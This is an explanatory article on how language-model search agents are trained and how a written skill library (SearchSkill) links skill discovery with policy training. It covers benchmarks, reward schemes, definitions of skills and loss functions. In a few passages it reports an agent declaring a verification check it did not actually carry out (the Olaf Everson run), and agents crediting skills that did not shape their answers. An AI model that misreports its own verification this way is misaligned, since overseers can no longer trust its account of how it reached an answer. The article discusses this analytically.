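# Explicit skill libraries as the link between discovering and learning search skills in language model agents

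## How language model agents learn to search

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine. It writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and then either writes another query or answers. Developers give models this tool because a model's own knowledge is limited to its training text, which covers obscure facts thinly. The agent has to learn what to search for, how to notice when a result is about the wrong person, and when it has enough information to stop.

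Most developers train the agent to imitate recorded searches that went well, or they let it search by trial and error and reward correct answers. Some do both. *SearchSkill* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent design, which adds a library of named, written search procedures and trains the model to pick from it before acting.

### The search loop

A run starts with a question. At each step, the model receives the history so far (the question, its earlier actions and every retrieved passage) and produces an action. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule that turns a history into a next action. If the action is a search, a retriever returns passages, the query and passages are added to the history, and the model acts again. The run ends when the model answers. The full record of a run is called a trajectory.

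Searches take time and money, so each run has a fixed budget. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the agent could search up to five times, and each search returned three passages.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) implements the loop with plain text markers. The model writes its query between an opening and a closing marker. When the closing marker appears, the surrounding program pauses the model, runs the query against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts the results into the text and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a prompt to rethink, and the turn still counts toward the limit.

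The loop matters most for multi-hop questions, where the agent needs an intermediate fact to find the answer. *ConRAG* (2026) gives the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The agent must first find the place of death and then use it in a new query. A single query about Billy Giles and currency will probably fail because one passage is unlikely to mention both.

Hu and colleagues show a run in which a Search-R1 agent badly handled a question about who became the first African American mayor of the most populous US city. The correct answer was David Dinkins. The agent's first query was the whole question without its opening words, "who was the". The query didn't name a city, and the retriever matched the words it had and returned Doris A. Davis, a former mayor of Compton. The second query asked only for the most populous city and returned New York City. The third asked for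 New York City's first African American mayor, and the results listed Dinkins below an unrelated mayor.

At that point the agent had made three searches and the answer was in its history. It used a fourth search to look up when Dinkins became mayor, which was not the question, and a fifth to resubmit the original question, this time word for word. It then output a stray search marker instead of an answer. Two searches were enough, one for the city and one for its mayor, and the SearchSkill agent made only those two by following a written procedure for chains of relations.

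Hu and colleagues emphasize the copied first query, which they define as one that repeats or paraphrases the whole question with its unresolved parts still in it. In this run, though, the copy used up only one of five searches, and the agent recovered at once. It missed the answer because it failed to stop searching. They also chose the run to illustrate a weakness, so it does not show how often such failures happen. In another of their printed cases, about the death toll of the second-largest volcanic eruption of the twentieth century, the Search-R1 agent first identified the eruption as Pinatubo, then looked up the death toll, and answered correctly in two searches. This shows that the agent can split a question, although it does not always do so.

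### The questions and the score

Research on these agents relies on seven public question sets. In three of them, most questions need only a single lookup. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) contains real anonymised Google queries, which annotators answered from Wikipedia pages. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), has 14,000 questions made from the Wikidata database, many about little-known facts.

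The other four are multi-hop sets. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions that each draw on several Wikipedia documents, including comparisons between two things. 2WikiMultiHopQA, introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), builds questions from Wikipedia and Wikidata using templates and logical rules. For example, a question about someone's paternal grandfather requires finding the person's father, then the father's father. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* because models could solve many older multi-hop questions by shortcuts. Each of its 25,000 questions joins two to four single-hop questions so that a step relies on the answer to an earlier one. The smallest set, *Bamboogle*, consists of questions that Google answers incorrectly. Its Hugging Face page lists 125 of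 them, so a single question changes the score by 0.8 points.

The usual score is exact match (EM), the share of answers that are identical to a reference answer after both are normalized. The code that Hugging Face hosts converts both texts to lower case, removes punctuation, articles ("a", "an" and "the") and extra spaces, and then compares them. If a question has several reference answers, matching one is enough. EM is easy to compute but strict. For example, "David N. Dinkins" would score zero if the reference answer were "David Dinkins".

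### Learning from examples

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good trajectories and train the model to reproduce the actions in them. For each action $a_t$ and the history $h_t$ before it, training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to raise $\log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, the log probability the model assigns to that action. The retrieved passages are used only as context, so the model is not trained to generate them.

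Often a stronger model supplies the training examples. *The Fellowship of the Query* (2026) reports in unusual detail how many of these are filtered out. A teacher model with 80 billion parameters attempted 5,000 searches. Filters removed 2,298 runs after comparison with the reference answer, 850 as duplicates, 254 for repeated searching and 108 after checks of whether the evidence supported them. The remaining 1,490 runs contained 16,488 actions. Each action became a training example in which a model is given the question, the progress so far and the evidence, and has to produce the teacher's next action.

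The student therefore trains only on questions the teacher could already answer, which are not a representative sample of multi-hop questions. It learns whatever the retained runs have in common. If the teacher tended to find the city before asking about the mayor, the student will tend to do so too, even though no example states the rule.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) can work without the teacher's examples. The model searches and answers on its own, a reward function scores the result, and training makes the actions in well-rewarded runs more likely. Jin and colleagues used about the simplest reward available, exact match (EM) on the final answer, which gives no separate credit for a good query or penalty for a wasted one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a penalty for drifting too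 far from the starting model. They also excluded the retrieved passages from the training signal so that updates would not apply to text the model had not written. With this exclusion, average EM for a 7-billion-parameter model was 0.431, compared with 0.343 without it.

A reward only means something against an expectation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the default algorithm in Search-R1, trains a second model to predict how well a run will go. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second model. It samples a group of runs on the same question and compares them with one another. Run $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

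$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the agent tries the mayor question eight times and two runs end in "David Dinkins". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful run gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed run about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful runs and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the failed ones. If all eight runs fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to training. This can hurt early on, since *Search-GRT* (2026) reports that an untrained agent struggles to write good sub-queries.

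Basic GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so good and bad search steps in that run get equal credit. *SearchEyes* (2026) tries to fix this. If the recorded mayor run had been one of the six failures, its sensible query about the most populous city would have received the same advantage of −0.58 as the copied query before it. A run that opened with the copied query and still reached Dinkins would have reinforced the copying. Some of this averages out over thousands of questions, but perhaps not all. *PROGRESS* (2026), which builds on Search-R1, argues that rewarding only the answer leads to inefficient searching and queries that combine several needs, especially in small models.

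Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO and reached a similar reward, but that its reward then collapsed after many training steps. Hu and colleagues compared SearchSkill with the GRPO versions of Search-R1.

Search-R1 became the standard point of comparison. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, call it the most widely adopted baseline with an answer-only reward. They retrained it and three methods that reward individual steps, using the same code and the same 9,000 questions, and the answer-only reward had the highest average in three of five settings. But Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, report gains from intermediate signals under matched conditions, so the value of step rewards is still disputed. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) reuses Search-R1's training data and its seven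 question sets.

Search-R1 is now dated as a system. It searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia for a few turns, while the search agent in *Rufus-Air* (2026) works on the open web with up to 100 tool calls per run in training and 200 in evaluation. Newer recipes also tend to combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) starts with SFT on 36,592 expert trajectories and continues with RL, and *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) also uses SFT before RL.

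Zhao and colleagues also tested whether training had made the agents better at searching, as distinct from answering. They gave the untrained model the histories of finished runs, asked it to write the next query at each step, and compared what its queries and the trained agent's queries retrieved. For three of the four methods, the trained agent's queries found a smaller share of the needed documents than the untrained model's. For Search-R1, the share fell from 41.7 to 37.2 per cent, although its queries also retrieved fewer documents it had already seen.

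The training data may be part of the problem. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had supporting documents missing from the usual Wikipedia copy. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once during training, presumably from memory. On 866 of them, some runs succeeded and others failed. GRPO learns from such differences, but these may have had little to do with retrieval, so rewarding correct answers can evidently improve an agent's answers without improving its search queries.

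### What training leaves unwritten

Neither method produces a description of the search strategy that a person could read or edit. The trajectories used for SFT are readable, but each of the 1,490 runs in *The Fellowship of the Query* records only one search. A reader has to infer the general strategy from many runs, and the student model may have generalised differently. A developer who wants to change the strategy has to revise the examples, retrain the model and check the result.

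RL leaves even less of the search strategy in writing. Jin and colleagues deliberately kept problem-solving advice out of their prompt, which fixes the format of queries and answers, because they wanted to observe the model's learning without influencing it. Zhao and colleagues describe the strategy as left "to emerge freely from the training signal", and they had to measure it afterwards. Starting from the same model, one method produced an agent that searched 2.99 times per question on average, and another produced one that searched 1.62 times. These averages are useful for describing the agents, but no one can change them by editing a line of text.

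These agents do write about what they are doing. For example, Search-R1 instructs its agent to reason in words whenever it receives new information. But that reasoning belongs to a single run, so correcting it does not affect the next one.

The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every run, is a better candidate for an explicit skill library. *Rufus-Air* puts search strategies there: split the question into independent parts, rephrase a search that fails, open pages instead of relying on snippets, and keep track of progress. A person can read and edit these strategies. But the prompt was written before reward training began, and whatever the agent learned during training went into its weights.

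Hu and colleagues object to making a student model "rediscover from SFT labels alone" what a written procedure could have supplied. Their own agent still has to learn how to choose a procedure and carry it out, so much of its knowledge of how to search remains in the weights. This leaves open how much of that knowledge should be in the weights and how much in separate text that a person can read and edit.

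## What counts as an explicit skill

Hu and colleagues define a skill as a reusable procedure that specifies when and how to perform an operation, so some written advice about searching doesn't count as a skill. In SearchSkill, each skill has an identifier, such as "derived-kinship-inference-join", and a card, a short text in ordinary language. The card gives the conditions for using the skill, the steps to take, the intermediate facts to establish, and a rule for when to keep searching and when to answer. A stored collection of cards is a skill library.

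One printed example shows why the stopping rule matters. A Search-R1 agent and a SearchSkill agent were both asked, "Who is Maria Luisa of Savoy's father-in-law?" Both looked up her husband, Philip V of Spain, and then his father, Louis, Grand Dauphin, who was the correct answer. The SearchSkill agent stopped there, but the Search-R1 agent went on to look up Louis's own father and answered "Louis XIV". SearchSkill's kinship card covers in-law relations by combining a marriage link with a parent link, and tells the agent to stop once it has followed both. Both agents could look up a relative, so the stopping rule probably made the difference.

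Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of skills for language model agents, give a more formal definition. They write a skill as

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

where $C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ is the procedure, $T$ is the condition for ending it, and $R$ is the interface through which an agent or program calls it. They argue for each part by removing it. Without $C$, nothing indicates when to use the skill. Without $T$, whatever called the skill cannot tell when to resume. Without $R$, the knowledge exists but no program can call it, and without $\pi$ there is only a description with nothing to carry out.

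The kinship card has the first three parts, but its interface is incomplete. $R$ includes a list of parameters and a return type, and the card has only a name. Refusing to call it a skill for that reason seems too strict for a text that a language model reads, and other definitions are looser. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, list an instruction document, supporting files and conditions of use, but accept that a system may leave some of these out.

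### Tools, prompts, trajectories and habits

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools, which expose operations, from skills, which record how to carry out a class of tasks with them. A search agent's tool is the search engine. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots, adds that a tool is a contract, because the surrounding software can check every call, while a skill is advice that the model "reads and may weigh". The robot system therefore never delivers an arm movement as a skill. Search cards are also advice. After training, SearchSkill's program runs whatever query the agent writes, whether or not it follows the card.

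Skills are harder to distinguish from tools when they are code. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classifies a plain web-search function as a tool, but a program that wraps it with several steps and a fallback to archived pages as a skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) classifies code by its history. A function supplied from outside is a tool, but the same function is a skill if the agent proposed it and keeps revising it. A ready-made wrapper with good recovery logic is therefore a skill by the first test and a tool by the second. The tests cause less trouble for search cards, which cannot run anything.

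Badhe and colleagues require that a skill be a separate unit, that the agent load it on demand, and that it describe a procedure. A system prompt can contain the same words as a card, but it is present in every run, so the agent does not load it on demand. The search strategies in Rufus-Air's system prompt therefore do not form a skill library. The agent never has to choose one of them, so its record contains no choice to inspect. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* offers a practical rule for sorting such text. Rules about one tool go in that tool's description, behaviour needed on every turn goes in the system prompt, lessons the system collects by itself go in memory, and everything else goes in skills. By this rule, "keep track of progress" belongs in the system prompt and the kinship procedure belongs on a card.

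The trajectory of the father-in-law run includes Philip V and every retrieved passage. A skill leaves out the particular people and keeps the steps, so it also applies to questions about other people's fathers-in-law. Skills are often derived from trajectories, but a developer or a model still has to work out which steps were general and which were specific to that question. A plan is also tied to one question, since the agent writes it for the task at hand and then discards it.

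Habits in a model's weights are harder to separate from explicit skills because both can produce the same behaviour. Zhou, Wang and colleagues distinguish knowledge that a model absorbs before deployment from knowledge it obtains while running. The first kind includes what they call "diffuse procedural priors", such as a tendency to break problems into parts. An agent that has learned through rewards to find the city before the mayor has a procedure of this kind, which is an implicit skill because it isn't written down.

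### Retrieval skills and verification skills

A retrieval skill guides what the agent looks up next. In SearchSkill, "bridge-entity-search" is an instruction to use a clue in the question to find one hidden intermediate entity, confirm it, and then search for the requested fact about it.

A verification skill helps the agent decide whether to trust what it has found. The "answer-grounding-check" card is a checklist to apply before answering. It covers whether the evidence supports the answer, whether the relation, units and period are right, and whether every link in a chain or comparison holds. Verification can involve more searching, and another card calls for an extra search when passages disagree, so the two kinds of skill are distinguished by the purpose of the step.

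An agent can declare a verification skill without actually verifying its answer. Hu and colleagues show a run on the question "Who died first, Olaf Everson or Abdul Wahab Khan Tarzi?" The agent found that Tarzi died in 1994. Two searches for Everson returned a different Olaf, who died in 1975, and the agent rightly ignored that date. It then declared the grounding check and answered "Abdul Wahab Khan Tarzi". The answer was correct, but it should have failed the check because the agent had never found Everson's date of death.

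### Six senses of the word

Li surveyed 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and found that researchers use "skill" for at least six structurally different things. The survey compares them on five properties. A skill is executable if a machine can run it, and editable in place if someone can revise it without retraining. It is portable if it works with different underlying models, and inspectable if a person can audit it as text. The fifth property is verification, which means there is a way to check whether the skill should enter the library. The table gives Li's usual verdict for each sense.

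| Sense of "skill" | Executable | Editable in place | Portable | Inspectable | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Yes | Yes | Partly: needs the same software environment | Yes | Tests, or feedback from running it |
| Short lesson in ordinary language | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirect, through success on tasks |
| Package built around an instruction file | Only if code is attached | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies: tests, judges, task results |
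| Change to the model's weights | Only through a compatible model | No | No | No | Observing behaviour |
| Stored memory or trajectory | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Indirect |
| Label for a capability | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | None |

Li treats the last two as borderline. The count of six is approximate because the survey's table also lists skills fetched from public registries, which overlap with the other kinds. The entry for labels shows a limit of inspectability as a test, since a label such as "expert researcher" is readable but has no procedure behind it.

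SearchSkill's cards fall between the second and third senses. They are written in ordinary language with no code attached, and the agent sees a short index first and reads a full card only after selecting it, as with an instruction package. A unit test can check code directly, but Hu and colleagues could test a card only by having a model search with it and checking whether the final answers were right. A poor card can pass this test if the model would have answered correctly without it.

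*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) finds at least five senses of "skill" and concludes that only skills written as code improve themselves without further training of the model's weights. That may hold for robots, but it does not hold for search. In SearchSkill, a model revises plain-language skill cards after failed searches while its weights stay fixed.

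### Four meanings of "explicit"

Calling a skill explicit can mean four different things, and each is useful for a different reason.

A skill may have a name, so that the agent can declare it and people can count in a log how often the agent did so. It may also have readable content, so that a person can find a mistake in the procedure before any agent follows it. A skill can have a name without readable content, as when a developer names a set of weight changes "comparison skill" but can't read the procedure they encode.

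Explicit can also mean that the agent loads a skill's text at the moment of use, since the text can influence an action only if it has been loaded. Systems differ in when they load it. *Skill-Venus* (2026) describes systems that choose skills once, from the user's original request, and proposes that agents search for skills again as new needs arise. SearchSkill selects skills before every action. The timing matters because some needs appear only after a search. For example, an agent cannot know at the start that two passages will give different dates, so it has little reason to load a card about conflicting evidence then.

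Finally, "explicit" can mean that someone can change the skill without retraining the model. In the robot system, a developer adds a new appliance or house rule by editing a file. Whether the edit changes the agent's behaviour depends on how much of that behaviour came from the text. This has to be tested, especially when the agent has trained on the old version.

A reader can check names and contents by opening the library, but needs the record of a particular run to check that a card was loaded, and new runs to check that an edit works. So a library can look fully explicit while the agent that uses it remains hard to interpret or control.

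### From options to Agent Skills

The idea of a reusable procedure with its own start and end is older than language models. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options to reinforcement learning. An option is a way of acting that lasts for several steps and responds to what happens along the way. It has three parts,

$$\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

where $I$ is the set of situations in which the agent may start the option, $\pi$ is the policy it follows, and $\beta$ is the condition for ending. In an earlier report, *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, they allowed for options that a designer supplies in advance, options that the agent learns, and mixtures of the two. Jiang and colleagues built their definition on this triple. Their $C$ corresponds to $I$ and their $T$ to $\beta$. The interface $R$ is the addition, because a higher-level policy picks options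 implicitly, without calling them by name.

Later researchers had agents find skills without any task to solve. In 2018 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each run, the program draws a skill number $z$ at random and gives it to a simulated robot. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the state $s$ that the robot reaches. The robot's reward is

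$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true number and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. With ten equally likely skills, a discriminator that is 90 per cent sure of the right number yields a reward of about 2.2, and one that is only guessing yields zero. The robot is therefore pushed towards ten behaviours that are easy to tell apart, such as walking and jumping. These are real skills in the reinforcement-learning sense, but skill 7 comes with no description. Someone has to watch the robot to find out what it does.

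Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, stored its skills as code. It set itself progressively harder tasks, wrote programs to perform them, checked the results and kept the programs that worked. Each skill had a name and readable contents, and the agent could retrieve it for a new task.

In October 2025 Anthropic announced Agent Skills, a format for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes each skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description. The agent starts with the names and descriptions of all installed skills, reads the rest of a SKILL.md file when the skill seems relevant, and opens other files in the folder only when it needs them. Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December 2025. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Agent Skills* (2025)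 that the specification was short enough to read in minutes and "quite heavily under-specified". The format specifies only how to package a skill, so the quality of the procedure depends on its author.

*Skill-Pro* (2026) combines the two traditions by writing all three parts of an option in ordinary language. One of its skills starts "when the task begins and no prior information or feedback is available". A person can read that condition and disagree with it, which they couldn't do if it existed only inside a trained classifier.

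### Hard cases

Hu and colleagues let a trained agent keep selecting skill names from the finished library but removed the cards describing the skills. Accuracy generally fell, though not drastically, and they attribute the remaining accuracy to a habit of splitting questions that the agent learned in training. The names may also have helped, since "parallel-attribute-compare" is nearly an instruction. In this condition the agent has implicit skills with informative labels, but no written procedure that anyone could correct.

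A label for recorded behaviour becomes a skill once someone turns it into instructions and gives them to an agent. Suppose a researcher sorts thousands of recorded searches into groups and labels one "compares two dates". The label may describe the searches well, but it cannot have guided them, because the agent never saw it. Recovering a procedure from behaviour is also hard. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) tested methods for inferring hidden skill texts from recorded runs, and even the best recovered only a small part of the original content.

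A card is harder to classify if the model has memorised its procedure. SearchSkill trains the model to reproduce actions taken with the cards in view, though not the cards themselves. The model could therefore learn a procedure and later follow it without the card. The card would still have a name and readable content, and the agent might still load it every time, but deleting it would have no effect. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) describes this possibility, in which an agent credits a named skill even though removing it would not change the answer. In that case, the card accurately describes an implicit skill. To tell whether a skill is explicit or implicit, a researcher has to delete or alter the card and run the agent again.

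The opposite problem is a card that no model ever loads. Zhou, Chai and colleagues hold that putting expertise into a skill is incomplete if the skill is "merely stored". A card can go unused for a time and still be a skill, as when a card covers conflicting dates and no dates conflict that week. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) defines skills by what they add to an agent's context at run time, which is too strict because it would seem to exclude any unread card. However, a card that the agent passes over even when it applies is documentation that has no effect. Zhou, Wang and colleagues list more than 700,000 skills on one public platform, SkillsMP, but that figure counts published skills, including any that no agent has loaded.

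### Who can be the curator

A skill library is externally curated when its contents are stored outside the policy's weights and fixed before the policy trains on them. The curator may be a person, a stronger model, or the same model that will later be trained. Curation includes writing the skill cards, testing them, merging those that overlap and removing those that fail.

According to Zhou, Wang and colleagues, human experts can write down exceptions and safety rules precisely, but they are slow, and the library needs upkeep. Models write faster. Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate the skills in one version of SearchSkill. In another, the Qwen model that was due for training wrote and revised the skill cards itself, with its weights fixed until the library was finished. Both versions count as external curation, which excludes libraries that keep changing while the policy trains.

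Other researchers use "curated" more narrowly, as the opposite of "self-generated". Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while self-generated skills lowered them by 1.3. This result gives reason to worry about the version of SearchSkill in which Qwen wrote its own cards. As a safeguard, that version scored the model's searches against human-supplied reference answers in the training data and protected skills used in successful searches from later removal.

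## How a library connects discovery to policy training

Hu and colleagues never change the library and the student model's weights at the same time. A skill generator writes and revises cards during discovery, while the weights stay fixed, and policy training then updates the weights without changing the cards. In the released code, the discovery scripts save the cards to a text file that the training scripts read, so a person can open the file between the two phases.

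### Growing the library

Discovery starts from six seed cards. They cover finding a hidden intermediate entity, comparing two things, extracting dates and quantities, dealing with conflicting evidence, copying an answer exactly from a passage, and checking the answer at the end.

The library then goes through four rounds of increasingly hard questions. The first round uses the single-lookup sets Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The next three use HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and MuSiQue, in that order.

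The generator can't read every training question, so a program first sorts them by type. It records the form of the answer, the approximate number of named entities, and cues such as dates, comparisons and aliases. Questions with matching profiles share what Hu and colleagues call a reasoning signature. The 79,168 training questions from Natural Questions fell into 1,086 signatures, and the 78,785 from TriviaQA into 5,130. The program then samples questions, capping the common signatures and protecting the rare ones. With random sampling, a few frequent patterns would fill most of the sample, leaving the generator little basis for writing cards about anything else.

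In the main version of SearchSkill, the generator is GPT-5.4. It receives the previous library, summaries of the question groups and some representative questions, then proposes additions and revisions. It may add a card only if the card would change how an agent plans its searches or checks its evidence. If an old card applies too broadly, the generator should narrow it. The first round encourages new cards, while later rounds mostly keep existing cards and distinguish similar multi-hop skills more clearly.

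A model with fixed weights then tries the cards on questions with known answers. Cards used in successful runs are protected. The generator can revise, merge or remove the rest, using the failed runs as evidence of what went wrong. The researchers also inspected the updates by hand.

Protecting a card because a run succeeded has the same weakness as rewarding every action in a successful run. If the model loads a comparison card for the mayor question, ignores it, and finds David Dinkins anyway, the card still counts as useful. Running the same question without the card would show whether it had helped, but would require a second set of searches for every card.

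The GPT-5.4 library grew from 6 cards to 20 over four rounds, with the generator adding five cards in the first round and three in each of the others. All six seed skills are still in the final version, and revision seems to have reworded old cards far more often than it removed them.

### What is on a card

Every card has six fields, which can be illustrated with the question about Maria Luisa of Savoy's father-in-law. "When" would match the question to the kinship card, because the question asks for a family role made up of two simpler relations. "Procedure" would have the agent find the husband and then the husband's father. "Checkpoints" are the intermediate facts to confirm, here that the husband was Philip V. "Continue" applies when one of the two links is still missing. "Avoid" lists typical mistakes, such as going one generation too far, and "Finalize" sets the conditions for answering.

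Four of these fields correspond to parts of Jiang and colleagues' formal definition of a skill. "When" is the condition of use, "Procedure" is the procedure, and "Continue" and "Finalize" together are the condition for ending. The definition has no equivalent of "Checkpoints" or "Avoid". Both are useful in search because a retriever nearly always returns something, including passages about the wrong person, which the agent needs a reason to reject.

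The table lists the 20 skills in the four groups that Hu and colleagues use, with the round in which each entered the library.

| Group | Skill | Instruction in brief | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | single-entity-relation-lookup | Search for a known entity plus the requested fact, and confirm that the passage links them | Round 1 |
| | surface-name-resolution | Match a nickname, former name or fictional character to the right person | Round 1 |
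| | superlative-ranking-match | Find the "first" or "largest" within the stated group and period | Round 1 |
| | forced-choice-option-resolution | Treat the options in the question as the candidate answers | Round 1 |
| | temporal-range-extract | Extract a date, count or measurement for a known target, with its unit and period | Seed |
| Bridge and chain | bridge-entity-search | Find one hidden entity, then search for the requested fact about it | Seed |
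| | bridge-disambiguate-then-hop | Use rare details to settle on the right candidate before the next search | Round 2 |
| | relation-chain-decomposition | Follow a stated chain of relations one link at a time | Round 2 |
| | multi-constraint-query-anchoring | Combine several rare clues in one query when the target is hard to identify | Round 1 |
| | sequential-hop-checkpointing | Keep the confirmed facts in a long chain, and restart from the last secure one | Round 3 |
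| | re-anchored-long-hop-decomposition | Use each confirmed entity as the starting point for the rest of the question | Round 4 |
| | temporal-anchor-carry-forward | Attach a time limit to the link it restricts, and carry it into later searches | Round 4 |
| Comparison and join | parallel-attribute-compare | Find the same attribute, in the same unit and period, for two named things | Seed |
| | bridge-comparison-planning | Identify the hidden entities on both sides before comparing them | Round 3 |
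| | derived-kinship-inference-join | Work out a family role by joining two family links | Round 3 |
| | multihop-yes-no-verification | Split a claim into parts, and answer yes only if evidence supports all of them | Round 2 |
| Grounding and verification | conflict-check | Run a targeted search when passages disagree | Seed |
| | verbatim-evidence-span | Copy the shortest answer that the evidence supports | Seed |
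| | answer-grounding-check | Go through a final checklist before answering | Seed |
| | reconstructed-chain-verification | Retrace a long chain to make sure the answer is about the intended target | Round 4 |

Conflict-check is the only skill in the verification group that calls for another search. When the agent is about to answer, it applies the other three to the evidence it already has.

Some of the skills overlap. The question about the first African American mayor of the most populous US city contains two superlatives, so superlative-ranking-match would be a reasonable choice. The agent in the printed run chose relation-chain-decomposition, which is also reasonable because the question is a chain from a city to its mayor. A question with three links could fit several cards in the bridge group.

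When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own cards, the library ended up smaller than GPT-5.4's. It grew to 8, 11, 12 and finally 13 cards. A smaller index is easier to choose from, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether Qwen merged skills sensibly or missed differences that GPT-5.4 noticed. This version is a useful control because GPT-5.4 is much stronger than the student, so any improvement from its cards could come more from the quality of its advice than from having a library. Qwen's cards contain only what Qwen could write itself with help from the reference answers.

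### From cards to training examples

A finished library gives the student no examples of how to use it. Hu and colleagues produce them with a teacher, GPT-5.4, which uses the cards to answer training questions, making three to five attempts at each. At each step, the teacher records a main skill, any supporting skills, the type of action, a query or a draft answer, and a checkpoint (a note of what it has established so far). When the teacher is ready to answer, a separate prompt cuts the draft to the shortest span that the evidence supports, because exact match allows no extra words.

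A filter then removes most of the attempts. A run survives only if

- its answer matches a reference answer exactly;
- it contains at least one search;
- every skill it names exists in the library;
- the main skill it declares fits the action it takes; and
- it doesn't use a supporting verification skill as the main skill before the final answer.

The filter also favours short runs with complete evidence and little repetition. In an early batch, 360 of 757 candidates passed, and in a later one, 2,859 of 8,000 did.

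Some of these conditions affect what the student can learn. Since every example includes a search, the student never sees the teacher answer from memory. That suits a search agent, although the agent may make unnecessary searches. Because of the condition on verification skills, the student sees final checks almost entirely in steps where the teacher answers, so it gets little practice in running a final check, finding a gap and going back to search. This may partly explain why the agent in the Olaf Everson run declared the grounding check and answered without Everson's date of death.

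The program also leaves out parts of a teacher's run when it turns the run into a training example. The student's format has room only for a skill name and one query or answer, so the student doesn't learn to write the teacher's checkpoints. It keeps no notes, even though the queries it copies came from a teacher that did. If it goes through the grounding checklist, it does so without writing anything down.

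The training set for the 7-billion-parameter model had 3,017 records. Of these, 1,445 came from earlier runs that had passed validation, and 1,572 came from 786 newer runs. There were two records per newer run, apparently because the researchers reused the end of each one as a separate example of when to stop.

### Splitting one decision into two

An ordinary search agent makes one decision at each step, an action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$. SearchSkill adds a choice of skill $s_t$ before the action:

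$$P(\text{skill and action}) = P(\text{skill} \mid \text{history, index}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{history, skill, card})$$

Here the index is the short list of skills in the library, and the card is the full text of the selected skill. The first factor is the probability of choosing the skill after seeing the index. The second is the probability of the action after reading the card.

Suppose that on the mayor question the agent selects relation-chain-decomposition with probability 0.8, and then asks for the most populous city with probability 0.9. The rest of the time it selects superlative-ranking-match, a less suitable card, but still writes the same query with probability 0.5. The overall probability of this good query is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

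The joint probability of a card and an action can always be written as the probability of the card times the probability of the action given that card. The design determines what the model sees for each factor. The model chooses a card from the index alone, so it may pass over an excellent procedure if the index entry is vague. It then acts with the selected card in view, without seeing the text of the others. This second restriction weakens during a run because cards from earlier steps stay in the history, so a card loaded for the first search can still affect the third.

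### Two stages of fine-tuning

The first stage teaches the student to name a skill and then act. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training runs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \lambda(a_t) \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\tau$ is a run and $a_t$ is now everything the student should write at step $t$, including the skill name. Apart from the weight $\lambda(a_t)$, this is the usual objective of supervised fine-tuning.

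The weight $\lambda$ makes some kinds of text count more in the loss. In the first stage, answers have a weight of 2.5 and search queries 0.8. A word to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 therefore adds about 1.73 to the loss if it is in the teacher's answer and about 0.55 if it is in a query. Hu and colleagues put more weight on answers so that the student learns to stop once it has the evidence. They put less on queries because many wordings would work equally well, and they did not want the student to memorise the teacher's.

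The second stage uses the same runs in a different layout. A program splits every step into a selection, the text of the selected cards, and the original action. The loss has a term for each of the two decisions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bank}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau} \sum_{t} \left[\log p_\theta(s_t \mid h_t^{\text{sel}}) + \lambda(a_t) \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t^{\text{act}})\right]$$

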